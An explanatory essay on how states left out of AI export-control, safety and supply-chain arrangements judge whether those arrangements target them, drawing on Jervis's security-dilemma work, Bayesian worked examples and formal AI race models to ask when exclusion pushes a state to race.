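# How excluded states read AI safety and export coordination between leading states, and when it makes them race

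## Which states coordinate on AI, and who is left out?

Governments coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) by jointly restricting exports of advanced chips, writing safety standards, forming coalitions to secure supplies, and holding talks about accidents and misuse. Coordination here means any agreed joint conduct on AI safety, standards or export controls, written or unwritten. Most of these arrangements have few members but affect many other states. A third state, or excluded state, is one that is affected by an arrangement but had no part in making it.

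How excluded states interpret these arrangements matters for safety as well as trade. A government that thinks others are cooperating to hold it back may build its own AI faster and test it less, so an agreement meant to reduce danger could increase it. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a chip embargo and a hotline.

Leading states are at the front of AI capability or control its key inputs. The United States and China are far ahead of the others. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. Japan and the Netherlands also count as leading states because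 their firms make machines that advanced chip factories depend on.

### What a government can withhold

An AI system learns from data through an enormous number of calculations, which run on specialised chips. Many countries have data and engineers, and China has plenty of both, but computing power, or "compute", is scarcer and comes from few suppliers. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute in Washington, attributes 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to U.S. firms, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Nvidia mostly sells its chips to others, so these shares measure who designs the hardware, not who has it. China's Huawei had a small but growing share.

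The market for chipmaking equipment is equally concentrated, with five dominant firms: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. The United States, Europe and Japan together produced 89 percent of the industry's value added in 2024, according to figures reproduced by American Action Forum. A country cut off from chips can still hope to make its own, but without access to this equipment it must first develop replacements, which takes much longer.

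Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, are a newer addition. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet can cut off that access by choice or on its government's orders. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the U.S. developer Anthropic. American Action Forum attributes the restrictions to the models' advanced hacking abilities and a reported "jailbreak", meaning a way around their safeguards. Access can't be cut off this way once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone can copy them and the copies can't be recalled.

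### What an export control does

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter checks whether the item is on a control list and whether the destination or buyer triggers a licence requirement. If so, the exporter applies, and the government grants or refuses the licence, sometimes after a long delay. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in which 56 percent had average review times of more than 180 days, and a third had waits of over 300 days. Because the industry replaces its products quickly,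 a wait that long can have nearly the same effect as a refusal.

U.S. controls also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under U.S. jurisdiction if certain U.S. technology, software or equipment was used to make it. The bureau claimed authority under this rule over ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls. The Dutch controls are coordination in the ordinary sense, but the United States had already shown that it would otherwise control the machines itself.

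Smugglers still get advanced chips into countries that export controls bar. Customers can also rent chips in a foreign data centre, so that no hardware crosses a border. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring such rentals under the same licensing. Controls by one supplier state do little if another sells the chips instead, which is the main reason for states to act jointly.

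For a long time, states coordinated export controls in a large group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its members agree by consensus on lists of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. According to CSIS, a new or revised control takes three years on average. Russia is a member and can block any proposal, so the United States has turned to acting alone or with a handful of allies. CSIS also recommends more work in small coalitions. Small groups decide faster, but they leave out more states, which then have less chance to argue about the rules before the rules bind them.

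### Four kinds of coordination

Joint export controls are the form of AI coordination that most openly excludes a rival. Since 2022 the United States has worked with Japan and the Netherlands to keep advanced chip-making equipment from China.

Safety and standards work among partners looks milder. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, has the Hiroshima AI Process, which includes a framework for AI developers to report how they manage risks. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but as Tanner and colleagues note, the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process. France, as host, brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the Évian discussions, but it was the G7 leaders who adopted the declarations.

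The United States launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition, in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. Its purpose is to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths (metals that much electronic and military equipment needs). It had 24 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands joined only in June 2026, well after it had begun to restrict ASML's exports, so a close partner in one U.S.-led arrangement can be missing from another. Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is not a signatory, but it endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate joint statement. More than a dozen "affiliate" countries, which have a lesser status, took part in the June summit.

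Rival states also hold safety talks with each other. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both limited to the United States and China.

| Kind of coordination | Example | Members | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint export controls against a rival | Controls on chip-making equipment, since 2022 | United States, Japan, Netherlands | China |
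| Safety and standards work among partners | G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, with the European Union | China, Russia and other states outside the G7 |
| Supply-chain coalition | Pax Silica, since December 2025 | 24 signatories by August 2026, among them the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union | China; Taiwan and the affiliate countries stand half outside |
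| Safety talks between rivals | U.S.-China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 | United States, China | All others, including Japan and the European Union |

The United States is a member of all four groups in the table, but China is building institutions too. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Beijing had proposed a year earlier. That same month, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a later expert meeting found the Geneva discussion abstract and its next steps unclear. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session.

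### "Super intelligence" in official names

The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the technology, which can confuse newcomers reading documents on their talks. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Statutes and older documents keep "AI".

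MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines SI as the same technologies that U.S. law already defines as AI, so only the label has changed. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine intellect well beyond the human one. When an American official speaks of an SI incident, that means an AI incident, which quite an ordinary system could cause.

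China still uses the term "AI" in its own documents. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in its fact sheet on the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to the same talks as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and has no item about terminology.

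### Inside one arrangement, outside another

A government can be a "third state" on one AI issue and a leading state on another. China, for example, took part in safety talks with the United States while its access to advanced AI chips remained restricted. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this agreement to CNBC and also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

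Japan belongs to the G7, controls a large part of the chipmaking equipment market, and helps decide what China may buy. But it is left out of US-China communication about dangerous AI incidents, even though an incident serious enough to need a hotline could easily affect Japan.

It is therefore more useful to ask which arrangements a state is outside, and what it stands to lose as a result, than to sort governments permanently into insiders and outsiders.

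### Aim, harm and belief

An arrangement can "target" a state in three senses, which people confuse: its makers aimed it at that state in particular, it harms the state whatever its makers intended, or the state's government believes it is the target. From here on, "targeted" has the first sense. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Trade figures can show harm but not motive, and a minister's angry speech may express a sincere belief or be a bargaining move.

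Export controls can harm states they are not aimed at, as China's own controls show. In April 2025 Beijing put several rare earths on its control list in reply to new U.S. tariffs. CSIS points out that the controls applied to exports to all countries, so buyers in states with no part in the dispute also had to wait for licences. In January 2026 China imposed controls on Japan specifically. Over the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 percent, and rare earth shipments by 78 percent, according to public data cited by CSIS. A Japanese magnet manufacturer may have faced late deliveries and higher prices in both episodes, although Beijing singled out Japan only in the second.

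A measure aimed at a state can also do less harm than intended, as the smuggled chips show. Washington and Beijing agree that the allied chip controls are aimed at China but disagree about their purpose. U.S. officials say the controls are meant to slow China's military modernisation, while Beijing says they are meant to hold back its economic and technological rise. By contrast, neither government's published description of the U.S.-China dialogue names a third state as its object, so any evidence that Japanese or Indian officials feel the talks are directed at them has to come from Japan or India.

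### Races, arms races and self-sufficiency

A country is racing when it develops AI faster or less cautiously because of what its rivals do. This includes dropping safety tests to keep up with a rival, even if development doesn't visibly speed up. A country that speeds up its AI programme because its own firms see a market is not racing.

An arms race is a competition in military capability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many of them call it a "technology race" instead. They accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military applications of AI. CSIS uses "arms race" more loosely, to describe how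 the United States and China answer each other's export controls with more export controls. That contest could continue for years without either country building AI any faster.

Self-sufficiency means replacing foreign supply with domestic supply. Observers mistake this response for racing more readily than any other, because both involve large sums of state money and talk of national strength. China had pursued it under the name "indigenous innovation" long before the chip controls. In 2025 the United States briefly restricted exports of chip-design software to China, and Beijing shifted funding to Chinese makers of it. Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, but according to CSIS the urgency continued. Beijing was protecting itself against the next cut-off. Funding design software doesn't show that Chinese developers went on to build AI faster or less carefully because of the American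 action, which is the evidence needed to call the policy racing as well.

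## How does an excluded state judge whether an arrangement is aimed at it?

An excluded state was not in the meetings that produced an arrangement, so it has to infer the arrangement's purpose from the published text, the list of members and some of the consequences. Even when the target is known, as with the chip controls, the excluded state still has to judge whether the countries behind the arrangement only want to protect themselves or want to keep the target weak.

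### The security dilemma

Political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that no world government can enforce agreements between states or protect them from attack. Each state therefore looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. British ministers objected that Germany's new fleet was a weapon against Britain, and Jervis thinks they were right. But they often overlooked that their own fleet threatened Germany too, whatever their intentions.

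This can happen even if neither side is aggressive. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so the problem remains even when today's leaders have good intentions and others believe they do.

How soon a state reacts depends on what it would lose by trusting wrongly. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. The sea protected Britain, so it could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. Strong powers surrounded Austria, which would have been in grave danger by then, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere early in his neighbours' politics. By the same reasoning, a state that buys all its advanced chips from the members of an arrangement will probably become alarmed sooner than one with its own factories. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are, and a government already inclined to see threats reacts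 faster and more strongly to the same event.

### Why outsiders tend to see a plan

In 1968, Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He suggested that this happens because some parts of any bureaucracy regard suspicion as their job, assuming the worst feels like the safe choice, and people who don't feel threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

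He also proposed that governments see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. An official knows from experience how much of his own government's policy comes out of bargaining between departments, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. But he sees only the finished policy of a foreign government, and it is simpler to look for one rational explanation. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes a similar habit among analysts who, like historians, construct a plot from fragments of data.

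The claim about coordination reappears in Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued 2017). Yuqi (2021), in *preception and misperception in IP*, a set of reading notes on the book, records an important special case, which is that states outside an alliance overestimate its unity more than its members do. Suppose that in the same month one member's trade ministry tightens a licensing rule, another's standards body publishes a safety test, and a third signs a declaration on supply chains. A government affected by all three will easily see a coordinated campaign, even though the three offices may never have spoken to one another.

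Jervis argues that a state harmed by an action is apt to believe the harm was its purpose. Because the members of an arrangement don't want to hide their intentions, they mistakenly assume that others perceive them accurately. The longer they have worked on a plan, the clearer its meaning seems to them, but people who were not in the meetings don't know what to look for.

An excluded state can harm itself by protesting. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the U.S. secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO, the Western military alliance, was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show that those who believe a treaty threatens only aggressors will conclude that any state objecting to it is an aggressor.

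These are hypotheses, supported by historical episodes and some psychological experiments. Jervis writes that there "seem to be" more cases of statesmen who wrongly feared an attack than of statesmen whom an aggressor lulled, but this is an impression rather than a count. In the best-known case, leaders underestimated the threat. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances, partly because of how they explained the First World War. An excluded state that becomes alarmed has not necessarily reasoned badly, because a government may do well to err on the side of alarm if missing a real threat would do far more harm than a needless quarrel.

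### Telling protection from hostility

Jervis argues that the security dilemma would nearly disappear if protective measures looked different from aggressive ones. States content with the status quo could then recognise each other and get early warning of states that were not. Distinguishability is how well an outsider can tell the two kinds of measure apart. Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to draw this distinction. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought the task hopeless, since whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that some cases are clear even if the line between them is blurred. A fortress, for example, can't occupy a neighbour's territory. But Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles,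 which seem just as defensive.

An arrangement's aim is also harder to judge when the technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examines how easily a state can tell whether another's technology serves civilian or military ends. This is hard to tell with AI, and harder than it is for an inspector at a uranium enrichment plant, because AI's inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) suit almost any purpose and a highly capable model can easily be moved from one task to another.

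Kot argues that governments consider the country that holds a technology as well as the technology itself. They look at how far private companies must obey the state, which shows in who owns them, who appoints their boards and who lends them money. They also look at how closely civilian and military industry are linked, such as whether the armed forces adopt commercial inventions and whether former defence enterprises now sell to civilians. Closer ties make it seem more likely to foreign governments that a chip sold to a company will end up with the military.

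Kot uses this to explain a change in U.S. policy. From the 1990s, Washington approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. Officials therefore had to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. Blacklisting companies had limited effect, because a blacklisted company could resume business under another name. As Xi Jinping's government tied companies, the state and the armed forces more closely together, U.S. officials found the distinction increasingly hard to draw and moved towards restrictions on the whole country, above all in October 2022.

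The thesis rests on one case, which Kot names as its greatest weakness. Kot also cites scholarship that finds public and private institutions even more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese, so ties of this kind cannot by themselves explain who fears whom. The thesis's evidence concerns how Washington read China. A state subject to an export control faces the reverse problem, and Kot finds that scholars studying it do not agree even on the terms. An export control sounds defensive in that it protects the supplier's own assets, but the same rule also stops another country from building an industry.

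When a supplier can't tell civilian buyers from military ones, it writes a broad rule. The excluded state then can't tell from the rule's breadth alone whether the supplier wants to restrict its military or hold back its whole economy.

### What an outsider can see

Outsiders still have something to go on. An excluded government can observe at least six things, some of them much more telling than others.

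- Who is admitted. The members may all make the equipment in question, or they may share nothing except an alliance. Absence from the list proves little, as the late Dutch entry into Pax Silica showed.
- What the rules restrict. States pay special attention, Jervis notes, to actions that a contented state would have no reason to take. A new railway near a border causes more alarm if it has no commercial value. At the London naval conference of 1930 the United States insisted on holding Japan to 60 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, where Japan asked for 70. The Japanese spokesman said that the extra margin made an attack possible, and that his public would think the Americans wanted to keep that possibility. An outsider can ask the same of an export control: how much does it forbid beyond what its stated purpose needs?
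- Whether the rules cover civilian goods. One analyst whom Kot quotes judged the economic costs of the October 2022 controls "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns that Washington cited.
- Whether compliance would earn admission. The U.S. Commerce Department keeps an "Unverified List" of foreign companies whose good faith it has not been able to confirm. Such a company can at least try to answer the objection. A ban on a whole country gives the company nothing to answer, and if no change of conduct would ever open the door, the outsider will conclude that the objection is to what it is.
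- Who bears the costs. Members that give up their own sales show that they are serious, though not what they are serious about. It is more revealing if a safety rule binds the members' own developers as tightly as it binds everyone else's.
- What the same governments do elsewhere. This can mislead badly. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen credited the German chancellor Bismarck with aggressive plans, when his main aim was by then to keep what he had. Jervis puts the error down largely to Bismarck's earlier wars. A government that meets the United States in a chip dispute will bring that experience to any American proposal on safety.

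### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. An arrangement is hostile if its makers want to hold the excluded state back, and benign if they have some other purpose. Before looking at the details, the state thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the arrangement is hostile. It believes a hostile arrangement would exclude it with probability 0.9. For a benign one, it puts the probability at 0.6, because small groups are easier to run and most of them leave out most countries.

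In a hypothetical set of 100 such arrangements, 30 are hostile to the state and 70 are benign. The state is excluded from 27 of the hostile ones and 42 of the benign ones. If it learns only that it has been excluded, the arrangement could be any of those 69, of which 27 are hostile, so its estimate of the probability that the arrangement is hostile should rise from 0.30 to 0.39. The change is small because exclusion is common among both hostile and benign arrangements.

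Next the state reads the rules and finds that they cover a broad range of civilian goods. It thinks a hostile arrangement would do this with probability 0.8 and a benign one with probability 0.2. Of the 27 hostile arrangements, 21.6 remain on average, and of the 42 benign ones, 8.4. The estimate is now 21.6 out of 30, or 0.72. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the odds of hostility are

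(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 2.57,

which is the same 0.72. Exclusion multiplied the odds by 1.5, and the content of the rules multiplied them by 4. Had the state found narrow rules instead, with the probabilities reversed, its estimate would have dropped to 0.14, below where it began.

The starting point matters a great deal, as a trusting and a suspicious government show when they see exactly the same things:

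| Estimate before any evidence | After exclusion | After exclusion and broad civilian coverage | After exclusion and narrow coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

So two governments can reason correctly from the same facts and still disagree about whether the arrangement is probably hostile. If Jervis is right about the tendency to expect hostility, it would show up in the first column.

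Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent once the purpose is fixed. Among benign arrangements, those that exclude the state must be no more likely to cover civilian goods than those that include it. This is doubtful, because a supplier that distrusts a country's companies may well both exclude the country and write broad rules. If 30 percent of the benign arrangements that exclude the state have broad coverage, instead of 20 percent, the final estimate falls from 0.72 to 0.63. An excluded state that multiplied the ratios for all six observations above could become nearly certain that the arrangement is aimed at it by counting one fact, the members' distrust, six times.

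Kot's argument suggests a larger correction, because where officials can't separate civilian from military use, even a supplier with purely military concerns will often restrict civilian goods. If the probability of broad coverage in a benign arrangement is 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.51. Broad coverage, the most telling signal, then loses most of its value as evidence in advanced chips, the field where governments most want to use it. Disclosure by the members could also change the estimate, if the outsider believes it.

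### Do states care about intent at all?

All this assumes that governments try to work out what others want. They may instead look only at what others can do and prepare for the worst. There is some support for this in Cold War practice, where, according to Schaub (2009) in *When Is Deterrence Necessary*, estimates of an adversary's intent came from analyzing its capabilities and combining that with worst-case scenarios of what it could accomplish. Analysts who work this way hardly consider intent as a separate question.

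But capability alone can't explain whom states fear. Jervis points out that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons. Kot makes the same point about chips: Taiwan's long dominance in advanced semiconductors troubles the United States less than China's progress over the past decade. In both cases, governments had decided who was a friend before they considered the capability.

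A narrower version of the objection is more convincing: beliefs about intent should explain less of the response to export controls than of the response to talks and standards. A chip control can push a country towards self-sufficiency through its effects alone, because a factory that can't get a machine needs another supplier whether or not anyone meant it harm. A policy of self-sufficiency therefore doesn't by itself show that the country believed the control was hostile. But talks between two rivals about AI accidents take nothing from a third state on the day they begin, so if that state reacts, it must be because of what it thinks the two will do later.

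### Telling belief from rhetoric

A minister who denounces an arrangement may mean it, or may want a concession abroad or a larger budget at home. The minister may also not speak for the whole government. Jervis argues that states tend to mistake a foreign ministry's position for the whole government's, because they learn about each other mostly through foreign ministries. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to a minority in favour of doing so.

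Official statements still matter, even insincere ones. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) builds a formal model of crisis bargaining in which "cheap talk", meaning statements a state can make without giving anything up, can change how an adversary sees that state's intentions. If real diplomacy works like the model, a complaint that began as a bargaining move can leave the members more suspicious of the state that made it. But finding out what the complaining government believes requires evidence that would be difficult or pointless to fake.

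Internal documents are the best evidence of fear, since they have no foreign audience. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903, written for the Committee of Imperial Defence, about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer reasoned that if both Britain and Russia built lines, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would only have wasted money. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so Britain should build. He never considered the possibility that neither country would build. This omission makes the memorandum fairly convincing as evidence of fear, because someone inventing a threat for effect would have had no need to work through the options in private and miss the cheapest one.

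Even internal papers are slanted, because departments write them to win arguments with other departments. Jervis observes that the CIA had a stake in the view that espionage was vital. Germany and Japan sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies. A fear is more credible if it appears in the papers of a trade ministry and a finance ministry as well as an army's than if only the army records it.

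Budgets are easier to observe. Spending is evidence that a state believes an arrangement is aimed at it when the money buys something the state would not otherwise want, such as a domestic chip that costs more and performs worse than an import still on sale. It also matters whether the state began spending after the arrangement appeared or was following an older plan. Lobbying makes spending harder to interpret, because companies that hope for subsidies have good reason to call foreign rules hostile. Kot discusses a related claim, that defence start-ups and their investors drive military spending on AI, and judges the evidence for it anecdotal so far.

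Another sign that a grievance is sincere is that the government gives up something it would have kept if it were pretending. Trager writes that states that believe others are hostile often change alliances, build weapons, mobilise troops, drain the other side's resources or even strike first. For AI, smaller signs are more likely. A government might refuse chips it could still legally buy, or turn down a seat that the members offer. A grievance that persists is also more likely to be sincere, since one voiced to win a concession should fade when the concession comes. By that test, China's continued push for its own chip-design software suggests a real belief that American supply is unreliable. Neither that push nor Chinese leaders' official statements are enough on their own to establish whether those leaders also believe that the controls exist to keep their country down.

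## When does being left out give a state reason to race?

A government that thinks an arrangement is aimed at it can race, build its own supply, hedge, ask to join, retaliate or wait. Its choice depends on how far it is from the frontier, how much it can spend, how much it fears being cut off, and whether it has any hope of being admitted.

### What an excluded state can do

| Response | What the state does | When it is attractive |
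|---|---|---|
| Race | Develops AI faster, or tests it less, because of what the members do | The state is close enough to the frontier to gain from speed, has money and chips, and expects to suffer badly if it loses |
| Build domestic supply | Replaces foreign chips, tools or models, even with worse ones | It fears a cut-off more than it fears coming second, and its home market can carry the cost |
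| Hedge | Buys from rival suppliers and keeps ties with both | It can't afford its own supply, and the suppliers compete for its custom |
| Seek admission | Changes its rules, or offers something the members want | The members admit newcomers on terms it can meet |
| Retaliate | Withholds something the members need | It controls such a good and expects the members to give way |
| Wait | Changes little and keeps watching | The harm is small or slow, or the state is too far behind for speed to help |

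States can combine these responses, as China did when it retaliated with rare earth controls and also funded its own chip-design software. But some responses undermine others. For example, a state that withholds minerals from the members makes its admission less likely, at least while the dispute lasts.

The responses also differ in speed. A chip factory takes years to build, but a government can tell its developers tomorrow to skip a safety test. Carelessness about safety is therefore the easiest way for a state to start racing under sudden pressure, and it needs no extra chips.

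A state that holds back in the hope of joining gains from doing so only if the members offer it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

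How bad losing would be matters as much as any of this. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Without the prospect of domination, they argue, losing is much less frightening, because the other nations can work together and may eventually catch up. A pact between the two strongest powers makes this less reassuring for a third state, because it removes the most useful partner that state could have turned to.

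### A contest between two leaders and an outsider

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Two leaders and one outsider compete for a prize. Its value to the outsider, V, is the difference between winning and losing. The leaders' combined effort is S and the outsider's effort is x. Each unit of effort costs 1, and the outsider's chance of winning is its share of all the effort, x / (x + S). On average it gains

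V × x / (x + S) − x.

One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by about S / (x + S)², which shrinks as x grows. The outsider should add effort until the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when VS / (x + S)² = 1. Then x + S = √(VS), and its best effort is

x = √(VS) − S.

Suppose V is 10 and each leader puts in 4, so S is 8. The outsider's best effort is 0.94, which gives it an 11 percent chance of winning. If the leaders agree to slow down and each halves its effort, S falls to 4, the outsider's best effort rises to 2.32, and its chance of winning rises to 37 percent. The leaders have done nothing to frighten the outsider, but it tries harder because the same effort now gives it a better chance of winning.

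Fear raises V, the difference between winning and losing. If the outsider comes to believe that the winners will deny it chips and models, losing becomes worse and V grows, say to 20.

| Prize V | Leaders' effort S | Outsider's best effort | Outsider's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.94 | 11% | 8.94 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.32 | 37% | 6.32 |
| 20 | 8 | 4.65 | 37% | 12.65 |
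| 20 | 4 | 4.94 | 55% | 8.94 |

If V stays at 10, the slowdown still lowers total effort from 8.94 to 6.32, although the outsider makes up about a third of what the leaders cut. But if the agreement that halves S also doubles V, total effort stays at 8.94, because it equals √(VS) and the two changes cancel. The agreement then only shifts effort to the outsider, whose share of the total rises from 11 to 55 percent.

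The outsider stays out when the leaders' effort, S, is at least as large as V, because even its first small amount of effort would return only V/S per unit, which is no more than the effort it puts in. With V at 10, it therefore stays out whenever S is 10 or more. As the leaders reduce their effort below that, the outsider's effort rises to a peak of 2.5 when S is 2.5, then falls to 2.16 when S is 1, because it no longer has to try as hard to win. The peak is always at S = V/4. With V at 20, that is S = 5, which lies between the two values in the table, so the leaders' slowdown barely changes the effort of an outsider that is already afraid. Restraint by the leaders can therefore raise or lower an outsider's effort, depending on how much effort the leaders were making beforehand.

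Most excluded states are also behind. A head start works like effort the leaders have already made, so one worth 10 units would raise S to 18 before the slowdown and 14 after it. If V is 10, the outsider stays out in both cases, but if V is 20, it enters with an effort of 0.97 before the slowdown and 2.73 after. Fear can therefore bring in a state that the leaders' restraint alone would not.

An export control also raises the outsider's costs. If each unit of effort costs c instead of 1, the outsider's best effort is √(VS/c) − S, so a control that doubles both the stakes V and the cost c leaves that effort unchanged. Talks between the leaders don't change the outsider's costs, so if they caused as much fear as a chip control, they would give the outsider more reason to race. But they probably usually cause much less fear.

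The example treats the leaders' effort as fixed, although real leaders would respond to a new competitor. It also leaves out accidents, so it covers how fast states race but not how careless they are.

### What models with accidents add

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be the first to use a dangerous technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and can see the other's level. In every period, a state may move up a level by luck. It then chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the top level of knowledge, the danger disappears. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes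 the assumption that each state can see the other's level.

Both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e, the "enmity" between them, lies between 0 and 1. Losing is never as bad as a disaster, so the model doesn't cover a government that would rather risk disaster than live under its rival.

A laggard holds back unless it catches up if enmity is moderate or if it would have little chance even by cutting corners. But a fairly capable laggard that faces a bitter enemy will gamble on a version of the technology it doesn't yet understand, and may push the leader into taking more risk as well. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace, in which runners far behind give up and the most tempted to cheat are those just far enough back to need to do so. In the model, enmity either raises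 the risk or has no effect. On this account, an arrangement that keeps a capable rival slightly behind and also makes it more hostile would produce the most dangerous kind of laggard.

Making the technology safer can backfire too. In one of their numerical examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of this causing disaster is below about 17 percent. At slightly higher risks the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent a leader that is still ahead does too. A shared safety technique that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 could therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful version instead of holding back.

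In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. They model two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that wins safely gains 1, but in a catastrophe each state loses C, which can be more than 1.

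If C is high enough, both states pause, and if it is low, both race. In between, under some conditions both would pause if they trusted each other, and under others the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". In a race where the loser gets nothing, technological uncertainty is low, and the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike, their formulas imply that the front-runner prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If a safe loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the laggard would stop at about 2.2, so a credible promise to share the benefits would reduce its incentive to race.

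The model is a poor guide to states that are far behind. It assumes that racing uses up no resources, so even a state with almost no chance of winning keeps racing until C passes about 4.2. In the contest above, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, such a state gives up.

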